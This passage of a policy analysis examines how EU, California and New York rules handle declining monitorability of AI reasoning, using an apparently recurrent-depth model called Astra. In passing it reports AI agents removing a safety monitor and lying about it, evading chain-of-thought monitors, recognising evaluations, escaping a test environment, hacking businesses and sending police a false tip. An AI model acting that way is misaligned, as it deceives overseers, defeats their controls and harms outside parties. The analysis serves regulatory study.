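The Code requires signatories to report a substantial loss of readability in a model's reasoning, but it sets no minimum level of monitorability. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can report that the reasoning has become less legible, explain why the risk meets its criteria, and release the model. The public sees at most a summary without commercially sensitive details, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI has told the AI Office about Astra's loops.

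The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. To do so, it needs specialists who can judge claims about opaque serial depth. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

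### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

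The law covers some failures of oversight, but it does not mention recurrent depth or require any particular architecture. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Astra agent that removed a safety monitor and lied about it might qualify, depending on how serious the consequences could have been. A developer would not have to report a model just for writing down less of its reasoning.

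New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office to oversee developers. Neither law gives accident victims a new right to sue, so neither raises *λ* directly. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $3 million for repeat violations. These fines are small compared with a gain of $200 million, so the laws' effect depends mostly on how customers, journalists and other regulators use the published information.

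### When disclosure changes a decision

To work in the example, disclosure has to cut the developer's $200 million gain by more than $140 million. Buyers who are at risk themselves might cut it by that much, but buyers who know that strangers will bear the harm may still choose the cheaper product. OpenAI's recent releases suggest that publicity alone has a weak effect. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more than 25 pages to monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and OpenAI sold Astra anyway. In November, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's successor was better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and released it too.

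Disclosure can still help indirectly. It gives regulators evidence for a tax or a standard, gives insurers a basis for their premiums, and shows rivals whether a competitor is showing restraint. But a developer can disclose only what it knows. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, argues that this makes an unreadable architecture convenient, because a company that cannot see misbehaviour has nothing to report to investors. He admits that he is speculating about motives, and a company that wanted to stay ignorant would be unlikely to have published so much on the subject. But his point about incentives holds, because under a law that requires companies to report only known incidents, a company that monitors less has less to report. Requiring companies to run specified tests, whatever they already know, removes that advantage.

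### Rules about a technique and rules about results

A binding standard takes the risky option away from every developer at once, so a cautious developer doesn't lose customers to rivals that use it. Any part of the $200 million that came from taking rivals' customers was never a gain to society. A ban may still be a mistake. If the design adds only one percentage point of risk, its expected harm is $100 million, and banning it could forgo up to $100 million a year of net benefit.

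Deciding what the standard should prohibit is harder. Suppose a law allowed no more than two passes through any block of layers. A developer running a 20-layer block three times, for 60 layers of computation, could switch to a 30-layer block run twice. The model would have to store ten more layers of weights, but it could do as much unread reasoning as before. The limit would also not cover a model with 60 ordinary layers, or one that carries an internal state from one token to the next.

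| What the rule limits | What it would catch | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loops | models that repeat layers many times | larger blocks, more ordinary layers, or a state carried between tokens |
| Opaque serial depth | added depth of any kind | a better base model that does more within the same depth, or a claim that its internal states are readable |
| Hidden misbehaviour that monitors miss | any loss of monitorability, whatever the cause | a model that recognises the test, or training aimed at the test |

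A rule about results works better for designs that nobody has thought of yet. It also covers the decline in readability that OpenAI's research found with better base models, which a limit on loops would miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts a system's actions and outputs among the evidence for monitorability, so under a rule based on its definition, a developer whose model wrote less could make up for it by watching its actions more closely. The Code of Practice similarly gives credit for other methods that achieve equal or better safety.

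A model that behaves well only during tests can pass a results-based rule, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. Rules on techniques are easier to verify. A sensible arrangement would combine both kinds of rule. Developers would report depth and any new way of passing internal states, and a large increase in depth would trigger harder tests by outsiders before release. The developer could keep the design if it showed that its monitors still worked.

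Even a general rule can become outdated quickly if it relies on a technical proxy. The chairs who led the Code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced. They recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, but Astra was on sale within 14 months of the Code's publication.

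### Accountability without a readable record

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in exchange for capability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, which involved far more than Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran code on other organisations' servers and sent the police a false tip. Google's Gemini escaped from another company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

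When an AI system harms people, there may be nobody to punish, because legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended, and an AI system is not a person whom a court can hold responsible. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law places its duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI system could break it. The legal site Just Security observes that criminal law usually requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, and that the unpredictability of AI models arguably shields their developers.

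That leaves the developer's own conduct. Aaron Rieke, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, told Keith's panel that lawyers would pursue the company, not the model. But whether the company was careless depends partly on what it could have seen. Without the agents' written reasoning, for example, investigators might have mistaken the Hugging Face attack for an attempt to steal data. An honest developer is also worse off when the record is thin, because it has less evidence to show that an accident was unforeseeable.

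Courts infer human defendants' intentions from their actions, without a record of their thoughts, and they could do the same with AI agents, whose actions leave detailed logs. A chain of thought was never complete evidence either. These points weaken the case for requiring written reasoning, but they are much weaker objections to a duty to keep whatever record a model produces and to show that somebody can still work out why it acted.

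### Cost, timing and small companies

The cost of restricting recurrent depth looks bearable on present evidence. By *SMELT*'s measurements, an ordinary model would need about 7 to 22% more training arithmetic than a looped one, which would add $37 million to $110 million to a $500 million training run. A rule that covered every cause of declining readability would cost far more, because it would also restrict better base models.

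A better objection is that such a law could come too early. AISI says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. A law requiring written reasoning could keep it in place after better ways of inspecting models had appeared, much as light water reactors stayed in use after the reasons for choosing them had gone. But waiting is also risky. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it, or that accepts any method giving equal insight, would limit the damage from a premature choice.

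Rules also favour big companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A programme costing $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion and 10% at one with $100 million. California therefore exempts smaller developers from its main duties, and the Code allows them simpler ways to comply. But small developers are also the least able to pay for an accident, and if the least careful company sets the level of risk, as in Polborn's model, exempting small companies could undo much of the benefit. Thresholds based on what a model can do would match the danger better than thresholds based on revenue. Public money for testing could then reduce the burden on small firms without exempting them.

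### When one jurisdiction is stricter

A strict rule in one place can push development elsewhere, or it can spread because companies would rather follow one rule everywhere than leave a large market. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the second pattern the Brussels effect. A developer can't avoid the EU's AI Act by moving its laboratory, because the act applies to models on the European market wherever they were trained. The developer can comply everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or leave that market.

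Suppose a quarter of the $200 million gain comes from Europe, and Europe bans the design. Complying worldwide would cost the developer the full $200 million. Offering a separate European version would cost $50 million in lost gain plus the expense of making it, so the developer would comply worldwide only if making it cost more than $150 million. For most architectures it might, since a different architecture usually requires another training run. Recurrent depth is an exception, because a company that had trained a model to work at several loop counts could run it at two loops in Europe and eight elsewhere by changing a setting. A European limit on loops would then protect readability mainly in Europe, and an accident caused by the version used elsewhere could still affect Europe.

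Reporting duties spread across borders more easily. Once a developer has tested a model's monitorability for the AI Office, sharing the results with others takes little extra work, though trade secrets and legal risk may still prevent it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. Other governments require less disclosure or make less of it public. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the United States has no general law requiring disclosure of every cybersecurity incident, while China requires companies to report serious ones to the authorities but not necessarily to the public. The Chinese developer Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that its model had found, and now says it will publish such findings through state databases.

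Prototypes are a gap in these rules. Rules that begin when a company sells a model only indirectly cover unreleased systems, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Code calls for signatories to assess risks during development, and California's law covers catastrophic risk from internal use. The country where a developer works has much more power than the EU over a prototype that is never sold in Europe.

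### Congress after the November elections

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no general federal law on frontier models. The White House Accord is voluntary. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order cannot repeal those laws, and an act of Congress would be a much more secure way to override them.

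Democrats made large gains in the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections, and do Rosario reports that some lawmakers are discussing a dedicated Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. President Trump opposes broad restrictions, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. A binding limit on architecture or capability therefore looks unlikely before 2029, unless he changes his mind or a serious accident increases support for one.

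Narrower measures have a better chance, such as a duty to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers or funding for government testing. A federal law might also override state laws. Developers would then have one set of rules, but if those rules were weaker than California's, the country could end up with less disclosure than it has now. Democrats gained governorships too, so more states may write their own rules while Congress and the president disagree.
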